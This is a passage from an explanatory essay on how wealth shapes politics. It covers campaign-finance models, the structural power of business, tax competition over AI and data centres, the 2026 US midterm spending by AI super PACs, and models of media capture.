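Money does least harm when donors want different things. Grossman and Helpman found that if every voter belonged to exactly one organised group, and informed voters were typical of the electorate, the parties would choose the policies that served voters best. This would hold however ignorant or impressionable the other voters were, because each group's money would counteract the others'. The harm arises when some people are organised and others are not. If AI reduced employment, trade unions would lose members and income, which would weaken one of the larger organised groups that oppose the interests of capital owners.

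Very rich Americans disagree about politics. *Rising Economic Inequality and Campaign Contributions from Very Wealthy Americans*, by Bonica and Rosenthal, tracks the political donations of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans, from 1982 to 2014. The group moved steadily to the left, partly because technology and entertainment replaced manufacturing and mining as sources of great fortunes. Republican donors gave more as they became richer, while Democratic donors' giving hardly rose with their wealth. Republican politicians therefore gain donations by making existing donors richer, whereas Democrats gain more by favouring industries whose owners tend to become Democrats, such as technology.

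Disagreement among donors protects the public only on the issues they disagree about. Billionaires who argue about the climate may all be content with low taxes on capital. Bonica and Rosenthal found little evidence that contributions drive the growth of the largest fortunes, and worry more that politicians spend their time on wealthy donors' concerns. A donor can also finance both sides. *Campaign Advertising and Voter Welfare* (Prat, 1999) models a lobby that thinks well of both candidates, gives to both and gets favourable policies from both, so voters have no better candidate to choose.

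Diminishing returns also limit what campaign money can buy. *Power-hungry Candidates, Policy Favors, and Pareto Improving Campaign Finance Policy* (Coate, 2003) assumes that a campaign that spends C reaches a fraction C ÷ (C + α) of the population, where α is a constant. If α is $1 million, the first $1 million reaches half of the people, but reaching 90 per cent takes $9 million and reaching 99 per cent takes $99 million. A donor with a hundred times as much money therefore cannot reach a hundred times as many voters, although the extra money could still buy repetition, or advertising in many more contests at once.

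Voters may also work out who paid for the advertisements. In Coate's model, candidates advertise only true facts about their qualifications, and voters know that the money probably came in return for favours. If a qualified politician is worth 10 to each voter but the favours would cost each voter 8, learning that a candidate is qualified is worth only 2, and few people change their vote. A candidate who promises donors too much therefore makes the advertising useless. Coate concludes that limiting contributions and matching private gifts with public money can always leave everybody better off, because voters respond more to advertising that nobody has bought with favours.

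Prat is less optimistic about what rational voters can do. A lobby often knows candidates personally, so voters may take expensive advertising as a sign that insiders think a candidate is able, even if the advertisements contain no information. An able candidate who refuses the money then looks incompetent. The lobby can keep raising its policy demands until voters are indifferent between an able candidate with a bad programme and an incompetent one with a good programme. Under some conditions voters would be better off without any campaign advertising, but once it airs, they still have reason to treat it as evidence of a candidate's ability.

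If both parties move to the donors' position, they leave room for a new party. In the worked example with half of the voters uninformed, a newcomer at 0 with no money could attract informed voters from both parties. If all of them switched, it would win 50 per cent of the vote against 25 per cent for each of the others. Grossman and Helpman's model excludes this possibility because it has exactly two parties. In practice, many voters stay loyal to their party for other reasons, and where the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, people hesitate to support a party that may come third. A newcomer that overcame these problems would then receive the same offers from donors.

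### Power that needs no donations

Parties may be reluctant to tax capital even in a country that bans all political donations. Companies decide where to build and whom to hire, and governments lose elections when companies stop investing. Political scientists call this structural power. *Pepper Culpepper*, the Blavatnik School of Government's profile of the political scientist, defines it as influence through the investments that politicians expect, as opposed to direct lobbying. Companies can have this power even when voters are well informed, because informed voters can also fear losing their jobs.

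The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made the best known version of this argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). According to Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom thought business differs from every other interest group because governments depend on companies for jobs, goods and growth. In a market economy, a government can't order companies to provide these, so it encourages them with tax breaks, subsidies, roads and protection from imports. An official who understands this "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" to give business what Lindblom called a privileged position.

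Blokland applies the idea to the car factory that Elon Musk's company Tesla built in Brandenburg, a poor and thinly populated German state. The factory was to employ 12,000 people at first, and other German states wanted it too, so parties had reason to court Tesla even without donations. Brandenburg's Social Democratic leaders welcomed Musk warmly, and the project required them to clear forest, build roads, move a railway station and find water in one of the driest parts of the country. In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which failed to get the factory, politicians argued about who was to blame.

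The same case shows that the power has limits. Tesla had planned to begin production in July 2021, but environmental tests, public hearings and appeals meant that it still had only provisional building permits at the start of 2022. The factory opened in March 2022. Musk complained about German rules but built there anyway, close to the established carmakers Tesla wanted to compete with.

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested the logic with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* and found it partly right. With suitable taxes and transfers, a government can divide consumption between workers and owners in almost any way without stopping private investment. But if owners expect such policies, investment falls before the government introduces them.

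A tax on money that owners take out of their companies illustrates both findings. Suppose a company has $100 of profit, investments earn 8 per cent a year, and the tax is 50 per cent. An owner who takes the money out now keeps $50. An owner who reinvests it has $108 to take out next year and keeps $54. That is 8 per cent more than $50, so the tax has not changed the reward for investing. But if the tax starts only next year, the owner can take out the full $100 today or keep $54 by waiting, so anyone who expects the tax will take the money out before it starts.

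If a party announces a plan to tax the owners of AI and moves ahead in the polls, investment may start to fall before the party has taken office or raised any revenue. Its opponents can then point to the damage during the campaign, while the party has to persuade voters that things will improve later. The party could promise less, or introduce the tax quickly and with little warning, which would give voters less chance to debate it.

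### How far governments undercut one another

Capital that can cross borders makes the problem worse. Suppose two countries each have $100 billion in company profits and a tax rate of 25 per cent. In each, $40 billion belongs to firms that cannot move and $60 billion to firms that will move to whichever country has the lower tax.

- If both charge 25 per cent, each collects $25 billion.
- If one cuts its rate to 20 per cent, it attracts all the mobile profits and collects $32 billion, while the other is left with $10 billion.
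- If the other matches the cut, each collects $20 billion.

Both countries now collect less than they did at the start, and each still has a reason to cut again. But their rates need not fall to zero. Below 10 per cent, a country that matches its rival's rate collects less than the $10 billion it could get by letting the mobile firms leave and taxing the rest at 25 per cent. If AI moved more profit into software and patents, so that $80 billion of each country's $100 billion became mobile, that threshold would fall to 5 per cent.

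Corporate tax rates have fallen much as this example would suggest, from a national average of around 40 per cent in 1980 to around 23 per cent in the early 2020s. But in rich countries, taxes on company profits have held steady or grown as a share of national income, because profits rose and governments removed many deductions. Governments have therefore competed hard on rates without yet losing revenue, though these figures cannot show how much they would have collected if capital had been unable to move.

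In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for companies with annual revenues of more than €750 million, in talks led by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. If a company pays only 5 per cent in one country, that country or another can collect the remaining 10 per cent, so a very low rate no longer saves the company much. In the illustration above, a 15 per cent minimum would leave each country with at least $15 billion.

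Ireland attracted foreign companies for years with a corporate tax rate of 12.5 per cent. Its government now expects the higher rate under the OECD top-up tax to bring in an extra €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

The agreement has large gaps. Since January 2026, groups with an American parent company have been exempt from the rules that let other countries tax profits that were undertaxed elsewhere, though they still owe a country's own top-up tax, such as Ireland's. This exemption covers most of the leading Western AI companies. Governments also have not agreed on how to tax digital businesses that sell in a country where they have little presence. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that governments have asked the OECD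 for a plan to continue work on the issue.

### Tax breaks for data centres

Governments can still compete in other ways under a minimum tax on profits. Dozens of American states exempt the equipment in large data centres from sales tax. Suppose a company installs $10 billion of servers in a state with a 6 per cent sales tax. The exemption costs the state $600 million, or $3 million for each permanent job if the data centre employs 200 people. The company will want the exemption again when it replaces the servers a few years later.

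Such a deal may still make sense for the state if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because the 6 per cent tax would then have raised nothing, and the data centre may pay property tax and bring construction work. But companies also choose sites for their electricity, land and fast connections. If three out of four such projects would have come anyway, the state gives up $2.4 billion for each one it actually attracts. Officials find it hard to tell which projects would have come anyway, since every company has a reason to say it might go elsewhere.

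These exemptions resemble the policies for which Baron expected contributions to work best, because a few companies gain a lot and each taxpayer loses a little. States would still compete for the companies even if the companies made no contributions. A governor who refuses an exemption may lose the project to a neighbouring state that celebrates winning it, whereas the revenue given up by granting one is never listed as spending. A binding agreement among the states not to grant exemptions would remove this pressure, but each state would have to trust the others not to offer something else, such as cheap electricity.

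A company also loses bargaining power once it has built a data centre. Before construction it can choose among many states, but afterwards it can't move the building, power lines or cooling system. The state could then raise taxes on it, up to a point. But Trammell and Patel cite a 30 per cent yearly loss of value for AI chips, and at that rate servers are worth only about a third of their original price after three years. The company soon has to decide whether to buy new ones for the same site, so it can threaten to go elsewhere every few years, much more often than the owner of a steelworks or a railway could.

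### How much freedom governments keep

Taxes still differ widely among rich countries, so structural power is weaker than its boldest supporters suggest. In the early 2020s taxes took about a quarter of national income in the United States and more than 40 per cent in France and Denmark, and companies invest in all three. Much of this money comes from wages and consumption, which are harder to move abroad than profits. That helps to explain why governments have kept so much freedom so far, but they may lose some of it if AI shifts income from wages to capital.

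Business also loses political fights. Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* (2016) describes how critics such as the political scientist David Vogel attacked Lindblom for overemphasising the structure of the economy. Culpepper's *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2015) notes that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile governments' supposed dependence on capital with how often business lost. Lindblom thought in 1977 that governments had been slowly gaining authority over business for decades, though Blokland argues that deregulation and privatisation reversed this soon afterwards.

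How far politicians favour business over voters seems to depend largely on public attention. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's profile, Culpepper found that business usually gets its way on the rules for how companies are run, which few voters follow. When voters start to care about an issue, politicians turn their attention from business to the public. A sales tax exemption for servers was once an obscure issue, but by 2026 some places were voting directly on data centres. Voters must hear about an issue before they can care about it. Culpepper treats the media as the main channel of feedback between political leaders and the public, so a media owner who could keep a subject out of the news would also make structural power harder to resist.

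AI could weaken two of the reasons that companies put up with high taxes. A carmaker may accept them to be near skilled workers, but a company that runs on software needs far fewer workers and can serve a country's customers from a data centre somewhere else. Carvalho also expects that if businesses and public services come to depend on leading AI companies, those companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a whole country access to critical applications. A company that withholds investment does its damage over years, which may give the government time to find another investor. A company that switched off the software used by hospitals and banks could do that damage in a day, unless the country had a substitute ready to run on its own computers.

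## What political money buys, including in the 2026 US midterms

The donor models assume that campaign money helps the politicians who accept it, presumably by winning votes. Donors might also get access to officials, influence over legislators' decisions, or a say in who runs for office. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

One reason to doubt that political money buys policy is how little is spent. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder put spending on the 2000 federal elections at about $3 billion, compared with nearly $2 trillion in annual government spending. Defence companies gave about $10.6 million, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. If contributions bought contracts at anything like that rate, companies should have given far more, yet most corporate committees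 stayed well below the legal maximum. The researchers concluded that individuals, who gave most of the campaign money, donate mainly because they enjoy taking part in politics.

Low spending doesn't prove low influence, however. In Grossman and Helpman's model, a favour that voters hardly notice costs the donor very little.

### Votes

Candidates who spend more usually win, but donors also like to give to likely winners. To separate the two effects, researchers look for a natural experiment, an accident of history or geography that changes how much money some candidates have for reasons unrelated to their popularity.

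*The heterogeneous price of a vote* (Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte, 2022) covers French legislative and British general elections from 1993 to 2017. To estimate the effect of money on votes, it uses France's 1995 ban on corporate donations, comparing candidates who had relied on companies with rivals who had relied on their party or their own savings. Spending more per voter consistently raised a candidate's share of the vote, though much less for radical and extreme parties than for mainstream ones. An earlier paper, *The Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche and Cagé, 2018), put the cost of one extra vote at about €6 in French legislative elections and €32 in municipal ones. At €6 a vote, a candidate who is 500 votes behind could catch up for €3,000, provided that nobody else responded.

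French law caps campaign spending, so an extra leaflet may be one of the few a voter receives, while American voters get far more. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on which candidate Americans chose in general elections was zero. Most voters in these elections already know which party they prefer. Kalla and Broockman did find some persuasion in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where party labels help voters less.

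These studies suggest that an extra dollar (h in the earlier worked example) has a substantial effect where spending is low or party labels are missing, and close to zero effect in an expensive American general election. A donor who wants the most votes per dollar therefore has reason to prefer primaries.

### Access and decisions

The best evidence on access comes from a randomised experiment by Kalla and Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom were political donors, to discuss a bill. Each request described the visitors, at random, either as donors or only as constituents. Visitors described as donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for those described only as constituents.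 When meetings with slightly less senior aides are included, the figures are 18.8 and 5.5 per cent.

About a third of the offices learned that the visitors were donors, so the first comparison is between roughly eight meetings and three. The exact ratio is uncertain, but because the assignment was random, it is hard to explain the difference by anything except the donations. Most donors still did not meet anybody senior.

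The evidence that contributions change what legislators do is weaker than the evidence that they buy meetings. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move legislators away from what donors wanted. Many of the remaining effects could be explained by donors giving to politicians who already agreed with them. *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, used share prices to test whether companies gain from having friends in office. If they do, a company's shares should rise when a candidate it backed narrowly wins and fall when one narrowly loses. The study found no such difference on average.

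That result is useful because investors would also value favours that never come to a recorded vote, such as a helpful clause or a call to a regulator. But the method would miss favours that helped a company's competitors equally and influence over both candidates in the same race.

*Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth* finds, by contrast, that politicians who receive more of their money from rich individuals are more likely to vote as the wealthy want, and argues that the money is a cause. If both findings are right, a corporate committee's cheque buys little, but dependence on rich people in general shapes how a politician votes. That fits the earlier suggestion that politicians take on donors' views by spending so much time with them.

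### Who runs for office

Money can also affect an election before anybody votes, if people who can't raise enough decide not to stand. In *Money and Politics* (2022), Avis, Ferraz, Finan and Varjão tested this using a Brazilian reform that limited spending by mayoral candidates in 2016.

Each town's spending limit was 70 per cent of the most any candidate had spent there in 2012, with a minimum of 100,000 reais. The limit was therefore 100,000 reais in towns where the top spender had spent less than about 143,000, and it rose by 70 centavos for each real spent above that. Towns just below and just above 143,000 were otherwise much alike, so if spending limits affect elections, the relationship between past spending and later results should also change slope at that point.

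Stricter spending limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made sitting mayors less likely to win re-election. These were local races, and the limits applied to everyone's spending, not just gifts from rich donors. Still, money seems to have been keeping some people out of the races. That matters for one of the earlier tests of narrowed choice, which is whether challengers who would raise a neglected issue can compete.

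### How much comes from the very rich

Cagé (2023) reports in *Political Inequality* that the top 0.01 per cent of the American voting-age population supplied 15.5 per cent of campaign contributions in 1980 and 46.3 per cent in 2018, when the group numbered about 25,000 people. Their share of contributions is much larger than their share of income. Cagé attributes the increase mainly to growing economic inequality and less to changes in the law, which supports the link from concentrated wealth to campaign funding.

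Political giving is also unequal in countries with strict rules. A French donor may give at most €7,500 a year to parties and €4,600 to a campaign. The highest-income tenth of French households make 51.5 per cent of political donations and receive 31.2 per cent of income. In South Korea, which also caps donations, the top tenth make 57.7 per cent of donations and receive 43.3 per cent of income. Cagé uses such figures to argue against the common view that America is an exception.

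At the very top, though, the two countries differ enormously. The richest 0.01 per cent of French households give 8.7 times as much as the average household, so they provide less than 0.1 per cent of the total, compared with 46.3 per cent for the richest American donors. The French figure covers households' donations to parties and the American one covers adults' campaign contributions, but that can't account for a gap of about 500 times. French limits still leave the well-off with more influence than the poor, but they prevent a few thousand people from providing about half of the money in politics.

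### Whose preferences policy follows

Another approach is to study who gets the policies they want, without tracking the money. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

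The preferences of middle-income Americans predicted policy fairly well when taken alone, but their effect fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page held constant what the affluent and the interest groups wanted. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when only a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four fifths did. Even the affluent failed to get most of the changes they strongly supported, because American institutions make any change difficult.

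Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) to count how often each group got its way when rich and middle-income people disagreed. Majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or about 90 per cent. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and middle-income people 47 per cent. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the result is consistent with an even split or a modest advantage for the rich.

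Both results can be true of the same data. If 55 per cent of middle-income people and 80 per cent of the affluent support a proposal, Branham and colleagues count the two groups as agreeing. Gilens and Page also use the 25-point difference, and find that a proposal's chances depend on how many of the affluent support it. But when two groups' opinions are so similar, it is difficult to say which group the government is following, and small survey errors can change the answer. The finding that ordinary Americans have no independent influence is therefore much less secure than the finding that they often get what they want because richer people want it too.

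Neither study provides much evidence about billionaires. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which a senior engineer or two late-career teachers might earn. Gilens and Page used these households as a proxy for the truly rich, whom surveys rarely reach. If AI moved income from wages to capital, these households could lose along with the median voter, and their opinions would be a poor guide to what the owners of AI wanted. The agreement that now protects the middle might then disappear.

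Later research found a similar pattern in Europe. *Not just money* (Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, 2021) compared responses to several hundred German survey questions from 1980 to 2013 with later policy, and found that decisions followed the opinions of better-off citizens much more closely than those of the poor. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) compared opinion with policy in many European countries and found a small advantage for the rich. German parties depend much less on private donors than American candidates do, so campaign money is probably not the main cause of unequal influence there. Other possible causes are that poor people vote less and that few legislators have held working-class jobs. A government could therefore still respond more to the rich even if large donors were removed from politics.

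### The AI super PACs of 2026

The November 2026 midterms were an early test of what AI fortunes can do in politics. Most of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Two rival networks dominated the spending. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

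Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Late in the campaign it added a third arm, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), Stan reports the industry's argument that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and help China. The Senate had already removed from a bill a provision that would have overridden state laws.

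Public First wants stronger safeguards and was founded to oppose Leading the Future. It also has an arm for each party. Its parent organisation, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million of this. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its own business.

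Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. The method is to raise a very large fund, spend some of it to punish a few opponents, and support allies in both parties. Of the $37.6 million that Citation Needed counts for Leading the Future's network, $18.8 million supported Republicans, $10.6 million supported Democrats and $8.2 million opposed a single Democrat.

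That Democrat was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He was running in the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, but he finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than any other general-election candidate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the roughly $10 million the network spent on the general election, however, went to safe seats. By Sledge's count in late October, the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

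### Why the spending figures differ

Different reports give quite different totals for the same races, mostly because they counted at different times or counted different things.

| What was counted | Earlier or narrower count | Later or wider count |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks, for and against Bores | $21.3 million (Sledge, October) | $23.2 million (Transformer, December) |
| AI money for Graham | Nearly $4.1 million (White, 4 November) | $5.2 million (Citation Needed) |
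| Money raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates | $80.8 million (Citation Needed) | More than $140 million (Axios, April) |

The December figures come from the news publication Transformer. According to its *About This Tracker*, an automated system takes them from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings every six hours. Later totals tend to be higher because new and corrected filings keep arriving after a race is over. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* lists $15.03 million from Public First's Democratic arm for Bores, and Transformer's *Think Big* lists $8.16 million against him. An October count by Citation Needed had only $13.2 million on the supporting side, which explains nearly all of the difference from Sledge's total. The combined $23.2 million still doesn't include all AI money in the race, because Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* had listed almost $2.5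 million from two other groups before the vote.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the election, gives the figure of nearly $4.1 million for Graham. A committee that began advertising only in mid-October accounts for about half of the later total, $2.51 million according to Transformer's *Building the Future*.

The two networks also account for only about $64 million of the $79 million. That total combines Leading the Future's $37.6 million, Jobs and Democracy's $18.5 million and the $7.9 million that Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* reports for Public First's Republican arm. Most of the rest presumably came from AI groups outside both networks, such as You Can Push Back, which a cryptocurrency billionaire funds.

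Fundraising claims are harder to check. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future announced it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The official filing, Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026), shows that the main committee received $25.2 million between January and March and had $51.1 million left. Outsiders cannot verify the $140 million figure because the network includes a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Adding up the committees' own receipts would count some money twice, because $24.5 million of the $25 million that Think Big raised came from Leading the Future.

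Even accurate totals do not show where all the money went. According to Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, Think Big and American Mission each reported paying almost everything to a single company set up shortly after the committee. The centre has filed a complaint alleging this broke the reporting rules.

### Did the money lose to an unpopular cause?

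One reading of 2026 is that AI money failed because voters disliked what it was for. The best evidence is the ballot measures on data centres. Data centres lost 40 of 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes voters in ten states backing restrictions because of electricity costs, land use and local control. Voters decided these measures directly, so donors could not win by influencing party programmes. However, the 41 places were not typical of the country, since people are most likely to organise a vote where opposition is already strong.

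Candidates noticed the change in opinion. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge describes general-election candidates each trying to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety. They were moving toward the median voter, as candidates ordinarily do, and away from what Leading the Future wanted. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

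The Senate and House results are weaker evidence, because party explains them at least as well as AI does. Most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which AI network backed them. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he then lost to a Democrat even though the state had redrawn the district to favour Republicans. If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's.

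The cryptocurrency industry had a similar experience in Ohio. When Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, claimed credit. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out, and he won. Since the industry spent heavily before both results, something else must explain much of the difference between them. The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a far better year for Democrats.

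AI money was also a small part of the total. Even if the super PACs had spent all $79 million on advertisements, that would have been about 2 per cent of the more than $4 billion spent on advertising in House and Senate races. We can't infer from one lost Senate race in South Carolina what ten times as much money would have done.

### Influence that general elections would not reveal

Alternatively, the industry may have been buying something besides victories in November. If so, its influence should appear in primaries, in what politicians are afraid to do, and in lobbying.

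Spending looked more effective in primaries than in general elections, at least for the cryptocurrency industry, which spent much more than AI did. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million the crypto industry spent in competitive primaries and run-offs backed winners. In competitive general elections, Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, lost three races out of four. The field experiments would lead us to expect this difference, but super PACs may simply be better at guessing primary winners than general election winners. In a smaller example from AI, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination for an open House seat (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

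New York's 12th district doesn't fit either reading well. The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so spending more was not enough to win. Leading the Future could claim that it kept out the legislator it most wanted to stop, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Nobody knows whether the attacks changed the result. In March, when spending stood at $2.55 million, each side had a poll suggesting that its own money was helping, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Assuming a turnout of 100,000 for illustration, the two networks together spent $232 per voter. At that level, much of the advertising probably reached people who had already seen plenty of it.

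The campaign against Bores could deter other legislators even if he would have lost anyway. Suppose 100 state legislators are considering sponsoring AI rules, and 40 drop the idea after seeing an $8 million campaign against a colleague. The industry would have spent $200,000 per abandoned bill, and none of those bills would show up in election results. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) likewise describes AI spending as partly a way of sending a message.

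But the message from New York was mixed, because a legislator who angered one set of AI donors attracted $15 million from another. The losses in November weakened that message further. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, which now has less basis. Measuring deterrence properly would require comparing how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after the attacks, while allowing for the growth of public interest in AI over the same months.

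The preference for safe seats is easier to explain as an attempt to gain access than as an attempt to change who controls Congress. Leading the Future spent an average of about $500,000 on each of 48 races, not counting those of Bores and Graham. A candidate who is almost certain to win does not need the help, but can remember it once in office. Grossman and Helpman's model also predicts that donors will favour likely winners. Sledge suggests that the aim may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", because a handful of members can be enough to block a law. Backing safe candidates also improves a super PAC's record. Fairshake's network claimed success in 86 of 93 races, but White found that it had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

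None of this proves that the politicians these donors supported will do what the donors want. The experiment on congressional meetings suggests they will probably give donors access, but the research on legislators' votes gives less reason to expect them to change their positions. The clearest test will be whether the new Congress overrides state AI rules without enacting strong federal safeguards, after so many candidates campaigned for more regulation. The rival donor networks want different things from such a law, which should make it harder for either to get its way quietly. They have less reason to oppose each other over taxes on AI profits.

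Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is another test. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that its projected cost approaches $3.3 billion, about 40 times what AI super PACs spent nationwide. The Democrat James Talarico won a US Senate seat after calling for an end to the exemption, but only the state legislature can repeal it. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, has called for a halt to new data centres until the legislature can pass restrictions. If the exemption survives, it may be because the industry has allies in the legislature, or because legislators fear losing data centres to states such as Oklahoma.

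## When governments or wealthy owners can capture the news media

Texas voters can punish legislators for keeping a $3.3 billion tax exemption only if they hear about it. A donor's advertisements can't stop newspapers from reporting the cost, but a deal with the newspapers' owners might. A government or a rich private interest can capture the media this way without censorship, by making silence or a slanted story worth more to an outlet than honest reporting.

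### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2005), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, worked out when a government can afford this. Their model has four steps:

1. A politician in office is either good or bad for voters. Voters cannot yet tell which, because the results of a war or a new railway may take years to appear.
2. If the politician is bad, there is some chance that news outlets obtain proof of it. They all obtain the same proof, and they can print only what they can prove.
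3. The politician privately offers each outlet a benefit for staying silent. An outlet either accepts and prints nothing or refuses and prints the story.
4. Voters choose between the politician and a challenger they know nothing about.

The benefit to a media owner may be cash or a policy that helps the owner's other businesses. Until 2003 the group that owned the carmaker FIAT controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers, and it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports or subsidies for new cars.

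Let r be the rent that the politician gets from staying in office, n the number of outlets, and a the audience revenue that an outlet earns if it alone has the story. If several outlets publish, they split that revenue equally. Let τ be the amount the politician gives up to provide an outlet with one unit of benefit. If τ is 1.5, the politician gives up 15 in money, effort or reputation to provide a favour worth 10 to the outlet.

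One published story informs every voter, so silencing only some of the outlets would be a waste of money. The politician buys either all of them or none. An outlet that receives an offer can therefore assume that all the others are going to accept. If it refuses, it will be the only one with the story and will earn a. It won't settle for less than a, which costs the politician τa, and every other outlet reasons in the same way. Silencing all of them costs nτa, and the politician pays if this is less than r. The government therefore captures the media when

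n < r ÷ (τa).

With r = 60, a = 10 and τ = 1.5, each outlet costs 15 to silence and the threshold is 4 outlets. The politician can silence three outlets for 45. Silencing five would cost 75, more than the 60 that staying in office is worth, so they stay free. If r rises to 300, the threshold rises to 20 outlets, and the politician can afford to silence all five.

The protection depends on each outlet demanding the full value of an exclusive story. If all five published, each would earn only 2. Replacing only that revenue would cost the politician 3 per outlet, or 15 altogether, and the total would still be 15 with fifty outlets.

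Politicians can also reward news outlets with access, such as an interview with the prime minister, which requires almost nothing of them. Besley and Prat found that having many outlets still helps prevent capture, because an interview that every outlet gets is worth little to any of them.

How easily a politician can transfer benefits to a news outlet depends on who owns it. Besley and Prat expect transfers to be easiest (τ lowest) for state-owned media without independent management, and hardest (τ highest) for private outlets with many small shareholders. Companies with other businesses that a minister can help are easier to influence than companies that only publish news. *Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) found that governments or private families, rather than many small shareholders, own the largest media firms almost everywhere in a sample of 97 countries.

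### What capture does to elections

Suppose half of all politicians are good, and news outlets have a 60 per cent chance of obtaining proof against a bad one. With free media, voters remove 30 per cent of incumbents, and the chance of having a good politician in the next term rises from 50 to 65 per cent. With captured media, elections still take place, but voters have no information about incumbents, so they remove nobody and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

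Data from 88 countries fit these predictions. Heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the five largest newspapers held more than three quarters of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Countries with concentrated newspaper ownership also had more corruption (3.5 compared with 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 6). Besley and Prat warn against reading this as cause and effect, since a long-serving ruler has more opportunity to close newspapers or hand them to friends.

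Political turnover is an imperfect sign of a free press. In a version of the model where bad politicians choose how much to steal, a more active press always leaves voters better off, but it may make politicians so careful that fewer get caught, so a country without scandals might have either a very independent press or a completely obedient one.

### When the rich do the paying

The five-link chain is about owners of capital, who want favourable policies and may not care which politician provides them. *Media Capture and Wealth Concentration* (Corneo, 2003) models a vote on a proposal that would make firms more productive but harm the public, as looser pollution rules might. Voters learn about the likely effects from media that may be secretly working with an interest group. In the model, more concentrated financial wealth makes biased coverage more likely.

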